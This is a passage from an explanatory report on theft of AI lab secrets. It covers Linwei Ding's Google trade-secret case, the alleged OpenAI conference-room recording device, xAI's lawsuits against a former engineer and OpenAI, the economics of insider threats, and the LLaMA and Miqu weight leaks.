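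For ordinary tasks and ratings, *E* is close to zero and theft makes little sense for a company that can pay. The exceptions are what a vendor isn't free to sell: a lab's exclusive datasets, its rubrics, and above all its plans. These are also useful to a lab that buys most of its data honestly. A Chinese lab could use a stolen list of Anthropic's orders to decide what data to buy, and the list could be worth more than the data ordered.

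Banning the sales would give Chinese labs more reason to break into the same vendors' systems. If a lab could no longer buy the data and had no other source, the $16 million on the other side of the comparison would fall to zero, and theft would pay once *E* passed $2 million. In practice, the lab would still have domestic vendors, its own staff and distillation. If the best of these were worth $8 million, theft would pay once *E* passed $18 million, about half the level at which it pays today. A ban might still be worthwhile, since stealing is harder to repeat every month than placing an order, but the vendors would need better security than Mercor had in March.

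## Two insiders: documents from Google, a recording device at OpenAI

Vendors aren't free to sell a lab's designs and plans, so a rival or government that wants them can look for someone who already works there. Two such cases came before American courts in 2026. A jury convicted Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, of stealing documents about the company's AI supercomputers. Prosecutors have charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, over a recording device hidden in a conference room that executives used. The allegations against him are unproved.

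### What Ding copied

The Wire China, a magazine that covers Chinese business, followed Ding's trial in detail. Ding was born in China, moved to California at 23 and worked for two chip design companies before joining Google in 2019. His job there included clustering, which means connecting thousands of chips to train a model too large for any one of them. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so a slow connection delays the rest of the cluster.

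Ding worked with Nvidia's chips and Google's own Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), which Google has used to train Gemini and rents to Anthropic. The jury found that he stole secrets about both kinds of system, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The secrets also covered the software that lets the chips communicate, the software that coordinates thousands of them, and a custom network card called the SmartNIC. Google meant some of the chip designs to give it an advantage over Amazon and Microsoft and reduce its dependence on Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

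The government counted 1,255 copied documents with about 14,000 pages. It identified 105 of the documents, or 2,425 pages, as trade secrets.

An expert witness for the defense thought it "very implausible" that anyone could rebuild Google's system, or even parts of it, from those 105 documents. He may well be right, since building a cluster takes a lot of experience that isn't written down. But a competent team could still use the documents to avoid repeating Google's expensive mistakes.

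### How Google missed the copying

Ding copied text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs, and uploaded them to his personal Google account. He began on May 21, 2022, with 129 files. Within about two months, he had uploaded nearly 600, including 55 that the government called trade secrets.

Google had software to detect such copying, but a member of its security team testified that pasting the material into Notes removed the author names and folder details the software relied on. The volume of ordinary traffic also hid the copying, because Google's system records about six million uploads and downloads a day. Even if each of Ding's 1,255 documents counted as a separate event, they would make up only about one in 1.7 million of the events recorded in a year.

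In early December 2023, Google's security staff finally noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files. Some contained information about employees, so the staff suspected he was planning to change jobs and take colleagues with him. On December 8, an investigator questioned him by video while he was in China. Ding said he had no other job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential material, and the investigator closed the case.

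Back in California, an intern was swiping Ding's badge so that he would appear to be at the office. Ding's laptop had an IP address in China, but nobody compared it with the badge records. The same month, Ding downloaded the stolen documents to his own computer.

The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits Google with detecting the theft. But The Wire China reports that Google reopened the matter in late December, more than 19 months after the first upload, only because somebody outside the company told it about a presentation Ding had given in Beijing. Google then suspended his access within about an hour. FBI agents searched his home on January 6, 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

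### What Ding stood to gain in China

In June 2022, Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi, a data security startup, offered to make Ding its chief technology officer for 100,000 yuan a month, or about $168,000 a year. That salary alone wouldn't tempt many engineers away from Google. The title and the chance to build a company were probably more attractive. Ding had first spoken to Rongshu's chairman, Yuan Ye, in May, the month prosecutors say the thefts began.

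That August, Yuan asked Ding to tell Rongshu's engineers about Google's internal library. Ding put off the request until his own return to China. He added that the documents were confidential, but that what a person knew stopped being confidential once he left the job. He was only partly right. An engineer can take general skills to a new employer, but memorizing a trade secret doesn't make it lawful to pass on. Ding's remark does show why a company may value the employee more than the files.

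Yuan and Ding planned a company that would build large computing clusters, and tried to raise $5 million to $8 million. At least three prominent investors met them and declined. One wanted more detail on how the technology would work, so Ding's collection of Google documents had evidently not been enough to persuade investors.

Ding left Rongshu in April 2023 and founded his own company, Zhisuan. MiraclePlus, a Chinese investment firm that runs a startup program, agreed to pay $300,000 for 7% of it. Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, offered another 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) if MiraclePlus's founder took part, according to a message Ding sent the founder. In his slides at the Beijing event in November, Ding promised to replicate Google's platform, improve it and adapt it to Chinese conditions.

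Around the same time, Ding applied to a talent program in Shanghai. China uses such programs to attract people with useful expertise, and the FBI has warned that the programs encourage Chinese nationals to steal technology. Prosecutors quoted his application, in which he wrote that he would help China reach an international level in computing infrastructure. The application is evidence of what he hoped to sell to the government by late 2023. It doesn't show that a talent program recruited him, since he applied more than seven months after the last upload in his main period of copying.

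MiraclePlus's terms valued Zhisuan at about $4.3 million, so a founder who owned the other 93% would have had $4 million on paper. MiraclePlus pays the same price for every startup it accepts, so this is a weak guide to Zhisuan's real value, but it is good enough for a rough calculation. Suppose the documents raised the chance of getting that $4 million by 5 percentage points. They were then worth $200,000 to Ding, and copying them cost him almost nothing. If getting caught would cost him $2 million in legal fees, lost earnings and time in prison, copying made financial sense only if he put the chance of punishment below 10%. He might have thought the chance was that low, because Google hadn't questioned him for a year and a half.

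Ding probably did not reason this way. He advertised his Google experience on a public stage while he still worked there, which increased his risk. His lawyers said he had taken notes to remember his own work. "He never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them," one of them told the jury, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the documents to anyone.

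### From fourteen convictions to a year in prison

On January 29, 2026, the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, with one count of each crime for each category of secrets. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine, and each theft count carries up to 10 years and a $250,000 fine.

The two crimes differ in what prosecutors must prove about the thief's intentions. For economic espionage, they must show that he knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The trial judge, Vince Chhabria, had ruled earlier that the foreign government doesn't need to have ordered the theft and the thief doesn't need to have handed anything over, according to Courthouse News. Even under this broad definition, the order of events made the charge hard to prove.

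| Period | Copying | Plans in China |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to April 2023 | Uploads the documents | Works with Rongshu and seeks private investors |
| May to August 2023 | | Applies and is admitted to MiraclePlus's program |
| September to December 2023 | Downloads the same documents in December | Approaches state-owned companies and applies to the talent program |

Chhabria did not see how Ding's dealings with state bodies that autumn proved what Ding had intended in April. Prosecutors replied that Ding had planned to work with the Chinese state from the beginning. They also pointed to the December downloads, but Chhabria objected that they had never presented those to the jury as a theft, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

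On August 20, Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He found no sign that Ding's Chinese colleagues had government ties or that Ding meant to give secrets to officials. By late 2023, Ding had only formed a wish "to make money off the Chinese government," Chhabria wrote, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes him calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble."

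The theft convictions stood. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the fine as $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts it at $2,500. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

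Ding's sentence was far below the ten-year maximum for a single count. But he also lost his career at a leading American company and may lose his green card. A potential thief with a well-paid job might fear those losses more than a year in prison.

On October 19, 2026, the State Department also sanctioned five Chinese firms tied to him: Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three investment vehicles linked to MiraclePlus. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or debt, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported that Beijing expressed strong opposition.

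For an investment firm, losing American money could easily matter more than a 7% stake in one small startup. Oddly, the sanctions hit MiraclePlus, even though prosecutors said at trial that Ding had deceived it, in part by posing as a Google vice president to give himself a reference. Rongshu, which was recruiting him when the uploads began, is not among the five. Chinese investors may now check more carefully where a founder's technology came from, but a startup that wants to hire someone from Google has less reason to change what it does.

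### The device at OpenAI

Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, joined OpenAI in July 2025, according to Kanchwala's *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?*. He had previously worked at Meta. Authorities arrested him on October 9, 2026, on a federal charge of secretly installing a recording device in a conference room, and OpenAI dismissed him, according to the Associated Press' *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

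Prosecutors say that executives used the room and that Alfozan had no authority to enter it. They allege that he hid the device in toilet paper behind a television, according to Lacsina's *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room*. OpenAI said it had reported the discovery to the FBI.

Ten days after the arrest, CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reported that, according to prosecutors, Alfozan had been in contact with the Saudi royal family and was preparing to leave the country. His wife and infant son had flown to Saudi Arabia that month on business-class tickets that a Saudi military official had allegedly bought. In late November, prosecutors also alleged that he had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential documents, and that he was affiliated with the Saudi government (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who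 secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*).

Alfozan's lawyer has said that he "came to the US with a dream" (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’*). The law presumes him innocent. The evidence about his connections should also be weighed separately from the evidence about the room. A Saudi engineer can know officials or members of the royal family for innocent reasons. The plane tickets, if the allegation is true, are harder to explain, but they don't prove who put the device behind the television or who was meant to hear the recordings. Ding's case is a reason for caution, because a jury took less than three hours to accept a connection to the Chinese government that the judge later found unproved.

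Saudi Arabia has recruited inside an American technology company before, though that is not evidence against Alfozan. In 2019, the Justice Department alleged that Saudi officials and an intermediary had recruited two Twitter employees, Ali Alzabarah and Ahmad Abouammo, in 2014 and 2015 to obtain private data about dissidents and other critics. A jury later found Abouammo guilty on six counts, including acting as an unregistered foreign agent, according to Straight Arrow News' *Former Twitter worker found guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia*. He managed partnerships with media companies, so his value lay in his access to users' records.

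If prosecutors are right about Alfozan, a government was helping to reduce the penalty he faced, because an employee who can leave the country with his family before anyone finds the device has much less to fear from an American court. Ding seems to have reasoned similarly. After discussing a boastful slide with a colleague, he wrote that he wouldn't dare return to the United States for some time.

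### Why record executives?

Engineers' documents usually cover one part of a system. In meetings, executives put the parts together and decide what to do. They might discuss whether a training run has failed, when the next model will be ready, which customer is about to leave or how much chip capacity the company can afford. They keep some of this out of documents because it is sensitive.

A rival could use a release date to time its own product, and an investor negotiating with the lab could learn the lowest price it would accept. A government might want to know what the lab had told another government, or which employees were unhappy enough to approach. Recordings can also help with later thefts if executives mention weak points in the company's security. A recorder might pick up a valuable technical idea, like the overheard phone call that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' experts described.

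Much of the information is useful only briefly. A launch date is worthless once the product is out, so the listener needs to get the recordings quickly and find the useful parts. AI has made searching them cheap. People speak about 9,000 words an hour, or roughly 12,000 tokens, so 200 hours of meetings would come to 2.4 million tokens. A model could read that for about $7 at $3 per million tokens, the rate used earlier to price distillation. Transcription costs extra, but an intelligence service no longer needs a large staff to listen to the recordings.

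### The price of an employee

Outside hackers have to get through a lab's defenses, find the valuable files and move them without setting off an alarm. An employee already has a password and a badge, knows the project names, can tell an important document from an outdated one, and can answer a buyer's questions after the theft.

Suppose some material is worth $200 million to a government. A hacking operation that costs $15 million and succeeds one time in ten has an expected net gain of $5 million:

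0.1 × $200 million − $15 million = $5 million

If finding, recruiting and handling an employee costs the government $3 million and the attempt succeeds one time in five, the expected gain is $37 million. These numbers are invented and leave out diplomatic penalties. An employee might report the approach or lack access to what the buyer wants, and most employees would still find it difficult to move a full set of model weights.

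Most people would not betray their employer for any amount of money, but a recruiter needs only one person who would. If 999 out of 1,000 people would refuse, a lab with 5,000 employees has five who might accept. Approaching employees at random would be dangerous, so a sensible recruiter would look for someone with debts, a grievance, a wish to start a company or relatives whom a government could pressure.

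Hiring someone away is safer than bribing them to stay and steal, although some moves between American labs lead to lawsuits, such as xAI's against a former engineer and OpenAI. But a government that wants documents or recordings from inside the building needs the employee to stay there.

### Pay and unvested stock

Technology companies often give employees shares that vest, or become theirs, in stages, typically over four years. Employees who leave early or are fired usually lose the shares that haven't vested. Companies use vesting mainly to keep staff, but it also makes employees more expensive to bribe.

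If we leave conscience aside, an employee will accept a payment *B* only if it exceeds the expected penalty:

*B* > *qF*

Say the chance of getting caught is 20% and the loss would be $5 million. The bribe then has to exceed $1 million. If the employee also has $3 million of unvested shares to lose, the minimum rises to $1.6 million:

0.2 × ($5 million + $3 million) = $1.6 million

With a 20% chance of getting caught, $3 million of stock adds only $600,000 to the price. If better detection raised that chance to 50%, the same stock would add $1.5 million. High pay does little to protect a lab that can't detect theft, and spending on detection makes the lab's existing stock awards a stronger deterrent.

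Vesting can also work against the lab. An engineer who has decided to leave may stay another year to collect the shares, with full access and little loyalty. A recruited employee collects the salary and shares as well as the bribe, and so has a reason to stay in the position the recruiter wants. Once the last shares vest, the employee no longer risks losing them. A lab could sensibly reduce an employee's access when it learns that the person plans to leave, but a disloyal employee has good reason to hide that plan.

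Money wasn't Ding's only motive either. After three years at Google he was a mid-level engineer, but in China he could present himself as one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build such a cluster. Permission to lead a project, or to leave openly and start a company, might have satisfied that ambition better than more stock.

### Catching insiders

DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* that, after Alfozan's arrest, researchers argued that AI companies needed tighter controls on which employees could reach sensitive information. Limiting access reduces what any one person can take, whatever their motive. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defense intelligence official, told The Wire China that the work against insider threats at Google, Ding's employer, had been "horrific."

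Some of the missing checks look cheap in hindsight. Google could have checked whether Ding's badge and laptop were in the same place, or stopped employees from uploading large numbers of PDFs from work computers to personal accounts. It could also have inspected his laptop after finding the 66 files instead of accepting his word. At OpenAI, regular sweeps of meeting rooms or a lock that admitted only authorized staff would have made the alleged recording harder.

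Each check has drawbacks. Ding's intern testified that colleagues often swiped one another's badges after Google required people to return to the office, so an alarm for every mismatch would have flagged many people who were just working from home. An alarm for a laptop in another country would have been more useful. Limiting access also slows research, because an engineer who can't read another team's results may repeat a failed experiment. If permissions and approvals take up ten minutes of an eight-hour day for each of 3,000 technical staff, the lab loses the work of about 62 full-time people.

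Staff also have to put up with surveillance. Google's system records about three trillion data points on their activity every day, yet it failed to detect Ding. Collecting more data would help little unless somebody picked out the few patterns worth investigating.

### Screening by nationality

Nationality is a poor way to find the few people who would steal, even though governments can pressure citizens who have family at home and offer refuge to those who help. Cases like these may still tempt a lab to keep Chinese or Saudi nationals away from its most sensitive work.

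Suppose a lab has 4,000 employees, 1,000 of them from countries it worries about. Suppose also that three employees would steal secrets, two of them from that group. Screening by nationality would put 998 honest people under suspicion and miss the third thief. Abouammo, the Twitter employee convicted of working for Saudi Arabia, was a US citizen.

A lab that shuts out honest people loses their skills and may send them to the competitors it is worried about, since they can work elsewhere. In a message to Ding, a colleague mentioned Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born aerospace engineer who left the United States during the anticommunist campaigns of the 1950s. Qian went on to help China build its first satellite and its first intercontinental missiles, and that help was worth more than any stolen document could have been.

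Academics of Chinese origin have also been unfairly suspected in the past. Under the China Initiative, a program of the first Trump administration, the Justice Department prosecuted a series of them, and most of the cases failed. Rights groups criticized the prosecutions, and the Biden administration ended the program in 2022. At Ding's trial, prosecutors told the jury that wanting to help China succeed is not a crime.

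A fairer rule would be based on conduct and undisclosed ties, and apply to everyone. Ding had a second job, uploaded hundreds of confidential files and lied about where he was. A lab can require every employee, regardless of birthplace, to report outside work and payments from foreign officials, and can investigate those who don't.

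## xAI's trade-secret cases against a former engineer and OpenAI

In 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of Grok, filed two lawsuits over trade secrets that it said departing employees had taken. It sued Xuechen Li, an engineer with a job offer from OpenAI, in August, and OpenAI in September. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco heard both cases. These are civil suits about competition for staff, unlike Ding's prosecution for economic espionage.

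### The case against Li

Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers. He helped train Grok and had access to every part of the company's technology, according to xAI's *Complaint* (2025). xAI paid him partly in stock and helped him sell some of his shares in the summer of 2025.

| Date in 2025 | xAI's allegation |
|---|---|
| July 23 | Li receives $4.7 million for shares |
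| July 25 | He receives another $2.2 million and copies files from his work laptop to personal storage |
| July 28 | He resigns, having already accepted a job at OpenAI |
| August 1 | On his last day, he signs a statement that he has returned all company documents |
| August 11 | xAI finds the copying in a routine review of security logs and writes to him, and he changes the password of the account holding the files |
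| August 14 and 15 | With his lawyer present, he admits taking files and hiding the evidence |

Li has denied wrongdoing, according to *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Stempel, 2026). xAI says it has a handwritten statement containing his admissions, which would be strong evidence if the company's description is accurate.

xAI accused Li of stealing its "entire code base," according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). It claimed that the material could save a competitor billions of dollars and years of work. That is hard to believe of OpenAI, which already had its own code and would probably have learned most from a few particular methods.

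xAI noticed the copying after 17 days, while Google took more than 19 months to discover the extent of Ding's. But by then Li had been gone for ten days, so the logs helped xAI in court without keeping the files in the building.

FBI agents searched Li's home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued, according to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a commentary on the cases by the law firm Beck Reed Riden. After learning that he was the subject of a criminal investigation, Li refused to answer many of xAI's questions, citing his constitutional right not to incriminate himself. A lawyer might well advise an innocent person to do the same.

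On September 2, Judge Lin ordered Li to hand over his devices and accounts for inspection. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) also barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed that its information had been deleted. The order doesn't settle what Li did, because it was temporary and his lawyer had conceded that Lin would issue one. OpenAI withdrew its job offer. xAI's suit against Li was still open when Lin ended the OpenAI case the following June.

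### What a plaintiff must prove

xAI sued under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a federal law. A company that uses it has to show that its information is valuable because competitors don't know it and can't readily work it out by lawful means. It also has to show that it took reasonable measures to keep the information secret. Finally, it must prove misappropriation, which means that the defendant acquired the secret by improper means, or disclosed or used it without consent. Improper means include theft, deception and breaking a duty of secrecy. Someone who receives a secret from a thief is liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, how the thief got it.

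The first requirement may be hard to meet, because labs publish research and rivals often discover the same techniques independently. In 2026, the federal appeals court that covers California overturned a $40 million verdict because the trial judge had made the defendant prove that the secrets were lawfully discoverable, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict*. A lab that sues there should therefore expect to have to prove that its secrets were not lawfully discoverable.

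The second requirement gives labs a legal reason to spend on security. xAI cited its background checks, staff training, encrypted laptops and monitoring. OpenAI replied that xAI had its employees discuss work on personal phones and sometimes kept sending company information to those phones after they left. If a court accepted such an argument, a lab that was careless with its files could lose its legal claim when they were stolen. But "reasonable" is a modest standard, and a lab can meet it without being able to stop a capable intelligence service.

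### Why the case against OpenAI failed

xAI accused OpenAI of recruiting its staff in order to get its secrets. It alleged that Li and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, had copied source code while OpenAI was recruiting them. It also complained about a senior finance executive and several others who had known confidential information. According to Beck Reed Riden, xAI's list of secrets included Grok's source code, the design of its computing clusters, its methods of cabling and cooling data centers, and its suppliers' prices.

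In its answer, OpenAI (2025) denied asking for or receiving any of this. xAI had pointed to a link that an OpenAI recruiter sent Li the day before he allegedly copied the files. OpenAI said the link led to documents about pay and benefits, in a folder Li couldn't upload to. It also said it sent his formal offer on July 28, three days after the alleged copying. That doesn't fit easily with xAI's claim that he had accepted before resigning that day, though a candidate can know an offer is coming. According to OpenAI, the finance executive left over what he considered unlawful conduct at xAI and first contacted OpenAI several weeks later.

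OpenAI argued in its *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) that "mere access is not misuse." It also pointed out that, by xAI's own account, Fraiture had deleted the code before he started at OpenAI.

On February 24, 2026, Lin decided that xAI's factual claims, which a judge assumes are true at this stage of a case, would not amount to a violation. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted in Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026). xAI had shown only that eight employees left for the same company around the same time.

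xAI's early success against Li had made this case harder to win. Because the restraining order kept him out of OpenAI, xAI could hardly argue that he had used its code there.

Lin gave xAI three weeks to revise its complaint. xAI asked for six months to investigate, but she refused because she thought it should have done so before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). The new complaint focused on a presentation that xAI said Li had given during recruitment. xAI alleged that OpenAI wanted to learn about Grok 4 because OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and other post-training techniques. OpenAI had earlier denied that any such presentation took place on the date xAI gave.

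On June 15, Lin dismissed the case again and did not allow another attempt. She reasoned that employers routinely ask candidates about their previous work, so the request alone didn't imply that OpenAI wanted anything confidential. Stempel quotes her as saying that companies could otherwise face liability "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work."

xAI filed a notice of appeal in July, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay about $1 million of its legal fees, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*. To get them, OpenAI has to show that xAI sued in bad faith. Most courts require a claim with no reasonable basis as well as an improper motive, and Beck Reed Riden says they rarely award fees. The dismissal will stand unless the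 appeals court reverses it, and civil appeals often take a year or more.

### Skill, memory and copied files

An engineer who spends two years training language models gets better at noticing when a run is going wrong, and that general skill belongs to the engineer. At the other extreme, taking home a copy of source code that the engineer had a duty to keep secret can be misappropriation, even if nobody else ever opens it.

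Remembered secrets are harder to deal with. Suppose the engineer moves to OpenAI and knows exactly which mixture of code, mathematics and web text worked best for Grok. Like Ding, she isn't free to pass on a secret just because she remembers it. Some American states allow an employer to argue that she would inevitably use it in a similar job. California's courts reject this argument because it would let companies stop people from changing jobs because of what they know. Under the federal act, judges also need evidence of threatened misappropriation, not just evidence of what a person knows, before they can restrict that person's new job.

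The rule is nearly impossible to enforce when the secret is that something failed. If a new colleague proposes a method that wasted three months at xAI, the engineer can suggest trying something else. She hasn't written anything down and may not realize she is using her old employer's knowledge.

### What a pay offer buys

Li's share sales brought him $6.9 million after 17 months at xAI, or about $400,000 per month of work, on top of any salary. Early engineers at a leading lab can earn this much, but it is not a standard pay package, because the amount depends on what investors would pay for shares in a fast-growing company. Li may also have kept other shares. OpenAI's lawyers, citing xAI's complaint, said that xAI had offered both Li and Fraiture "millions of dollars" in cash and stock to keep them. Mercor offered Micro1's staff signing bonuses of up to $2 million, which suggests that smaller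 companies in the industry also pay heavily for experience.

Part of such an offer is for knowledge that the previous employer paid to produce. In a hypothetical example, an engineer's general skill is worth $3 million a year to any lab. She also knows the results of experiments that cost her employer $10 million and that a rival would otherwise have to repeat. The rival can offer her up to $13 million for the first year and still break even. Her employer gets none of the extra $10 million.

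The employer could match the offer, but if 40 colleagues know the same result, it would have to pay all 41 people the extra $10 million to be safe, because the rival needs to hire only one of them. The employer would then be spending $410 million to protect $10 million of research. High pay can keep a few people who know something unusual, but it is too expensive a way to protect a secret that a whole team shares.

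A large lab has much less reason to accept copied files. Beck Reed Riden notes that if a court found misappropriation, it could issue orders affecting OpenAI's main products. At the run rate OpenAI reached in August 2026, suspending all sales for a month would cost it about $3.3 billion. A 1% chance of that is an expected loss of $33 million, which is probably more than a folder of a competitor's code is worth. OpenAI says it requires new employees to agree not to bring in confidential information. A company that wanted to avoid stolen files would be expected to have this policy, but it would also be useful to a company that preferred not to know what its recruits remembered.

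### Who gains when engineers move

California also refuses to enforce non-compete clauses, which bar employees from joining a competitor after they leave. Engineers benefit because employers have to pay them close to what rivals would. Customers benefit when a useful method spreads to several labs, which then have to compete on price. Ideas from different labs can also be more useful when combined. As OpenAI pointed out, xAI's founders included people who had worked at OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, so xAI gained from the same freedom to change jobs that later let its own staff leave.

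The drawback is that labs have less reason to do research. Suppose a project costs $40 million and earns a lab $6 million for every month that no competitor has the result. If the lead lasts eight months, the lab earns $48 million and the project is worthwhile. If hiring lets rivals catch up after five months, the lab earns $30 million and wouldn't start the project. The lab may also gain by hiring from its rivals, but it can do that without running the project, so the gain doesn't make the project worthwhile.

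Employee mobility has not stopped research spending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute grew sharply from 2024 to 2025, under California rules that let employees move between labs. Stricter rules might have encouraged more research, or left each lab repeating the others' failed experiments. The public probably gains from letting people move while punishing those who take files, because this preserves most of the benefits of mobility and still protects secrets too detailed to remember.

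A lawsuit can discourage employees from leaving even if it fails. OpenAI accuses xAI of suing to frighten its staff, and by xAI's own account, some of the people it named did nothing except change jobs. If a suit costs $1 million and makes 100 engineers each willing to stay for $10,000 less, the lab recovers the full cost. xAI's motives are disputed, but a lab could find such a suit worthwhile even if it had lost no secrets.

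### Finding a secret inside a model

If its case had survived, xAI would have had to show that OpenAI used its secrets. Trade-secret plaintiffs often do this by examining the competitor's product. In one software case, the competitor's program had the same odd bugs as the plaintiff's. In a 2019 case about self-driving cars, the competitor demonstrated advanced abilities only ten weeks after an employee left the plaintiff. An expert said nobody could have developed them independently in that time, and the court issued a preliminary injunction.

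Neither method works well for language models. Leading labs regularly release improved models, so a sudden improvement could easily come from honest research. A model's weights also contain no obvious copy of the method used to train it, and even its developers can't fully explain how it produces its answers. The best evidence would be in the lab's internal code, messages and experiment records. A plaintiff normally can't see those until it persuades a judge to let the case continue, and it needs some evidence to do that. A lab that used a remembered secret would therefore run little risk of getting caught.

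Lin found that xAI had not plausibly connected OpenAI to what Li and Fraiture allegedly did. She did not find that the two were innocent or that xAI's code was worthless, so xAI's defeat is weak evidence of how often American labs take one another's secrets. The public evidence that Li copied files is fairly strong, but it comes mostly from xAI. There is no public evidence that OpenAI received the files.

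In July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had worked with former Apple employees to take confidential information and speed up its consumer hardware business, according to Law360's *Quinn Emanuel To Rep OpenAI In Apple Trade Secrets Fight*. The claims are unproved, but Apple may have a better chance than xAI of showing that OpenAI used its trade secrets, because Apple's engineers could buy and take apart any device OpenAI sells.

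## Leaked weights and the restricted model Claude Mythos Preview

Anyone with suitable chips can run a model once they have its weights file, whereas OpenAI's engineers would have had to study and adapt a folder of xAI's code for it to be useful. Two developers have lost control of their weights in well-documented leaks, Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

### LLaMA and Miqu

In February 2023, Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights. It gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. The next month, somebody posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, copies spread quickly as torrents, which people download from one another's computers instead of a central server. One person asked Meta to add the torrent link to its own page on the code-sharing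 site GitHub.

A Meta spokesperson defended sharing models with researchers. The company also asked GitHub to remove a tool for downloading the weights, but it could not delete copies already on other people's computers.

Within days, hobbyists had the smallest LLaMA running on laptops. Researchers at Stanford built Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that follows instructions, but held back its weights while they talked to Meta. In its commentary *Runaway LLaMA*, the education company DeepLearning.AI called it ironic that careful researchers would respect Meta's rules while bad actors used the leaked copy, but it still thought open models had done far more good than harm. Meta wasn't selling LLaMA, so it lost control of the model rather than revenue, and that July it let almost anyone download the successor, Llama 2.

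A Mistral model called Miqu-1-70B leaked online in January 2024. Users benchmarked it, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that it equaled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open-weight model, in most tests. In one test, it beat every model except GPT-4. Some users suspected that Mistral had leaked it on purpose, since the company often released models without announcing them.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then explained that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model, according to VentureBeat. Mistral had made it by retraining Meta's Llama 2 to start working with a few customers quickly. The leaked copy was quantized, with each weight rounded to a shorter number to shrink the file. At five bits per weight, a model of this size takes about 44 gigabytes instead of the usual 140. The copy also had a watermark, a hidden mark that can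 help a developer trace a leak. Mensch didn't demand that the poster take the file down and only suggested crediting Mistral.

Meta and Mistral had given complete copies of their weights to outsiders, so nobody had to break into either company. The leading labs don't do this with their best models.

### No confirmed theft of a leading lab's weights

As of early December 2026, there was no publicly confirmed theft of the weights of a leading lab's closed model. Reports that seem to describe model theft usually turn out to be about model outputs. For example, eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) covers the September advisory about distillation, and that advisory doesn't accuse the Chinese developers of taking weights.

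This is only weak evidence that the weights are safe. An intelligence service that stole weights would keep the theft secret, as would a company that had copied a vendor's rubrics, and the lab might never notice the theft or might prefer not to announce it. If five labs each had a 5% chance per year of having their weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft over three years would be 54%. If one theft in five became public, there would still be an 86% chance that the public heard of none.

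### What limits the value of a stolen file

A thief needs chips to run a stolen model. Leading labs don't publish the size of their models, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*. At one byte per weight, the model takes up 2.8 terabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so 20 of them would just hold the weights, and a practical setup might use 24. At the $2 an hour per chip assumed earlier, 24 chips would cost about $35,000 a month. That could be enough for a small team of hackers, but a business with millions of users would need thousands of chips, as well as engineers who can keep them running with software written for an unfamiliar model.

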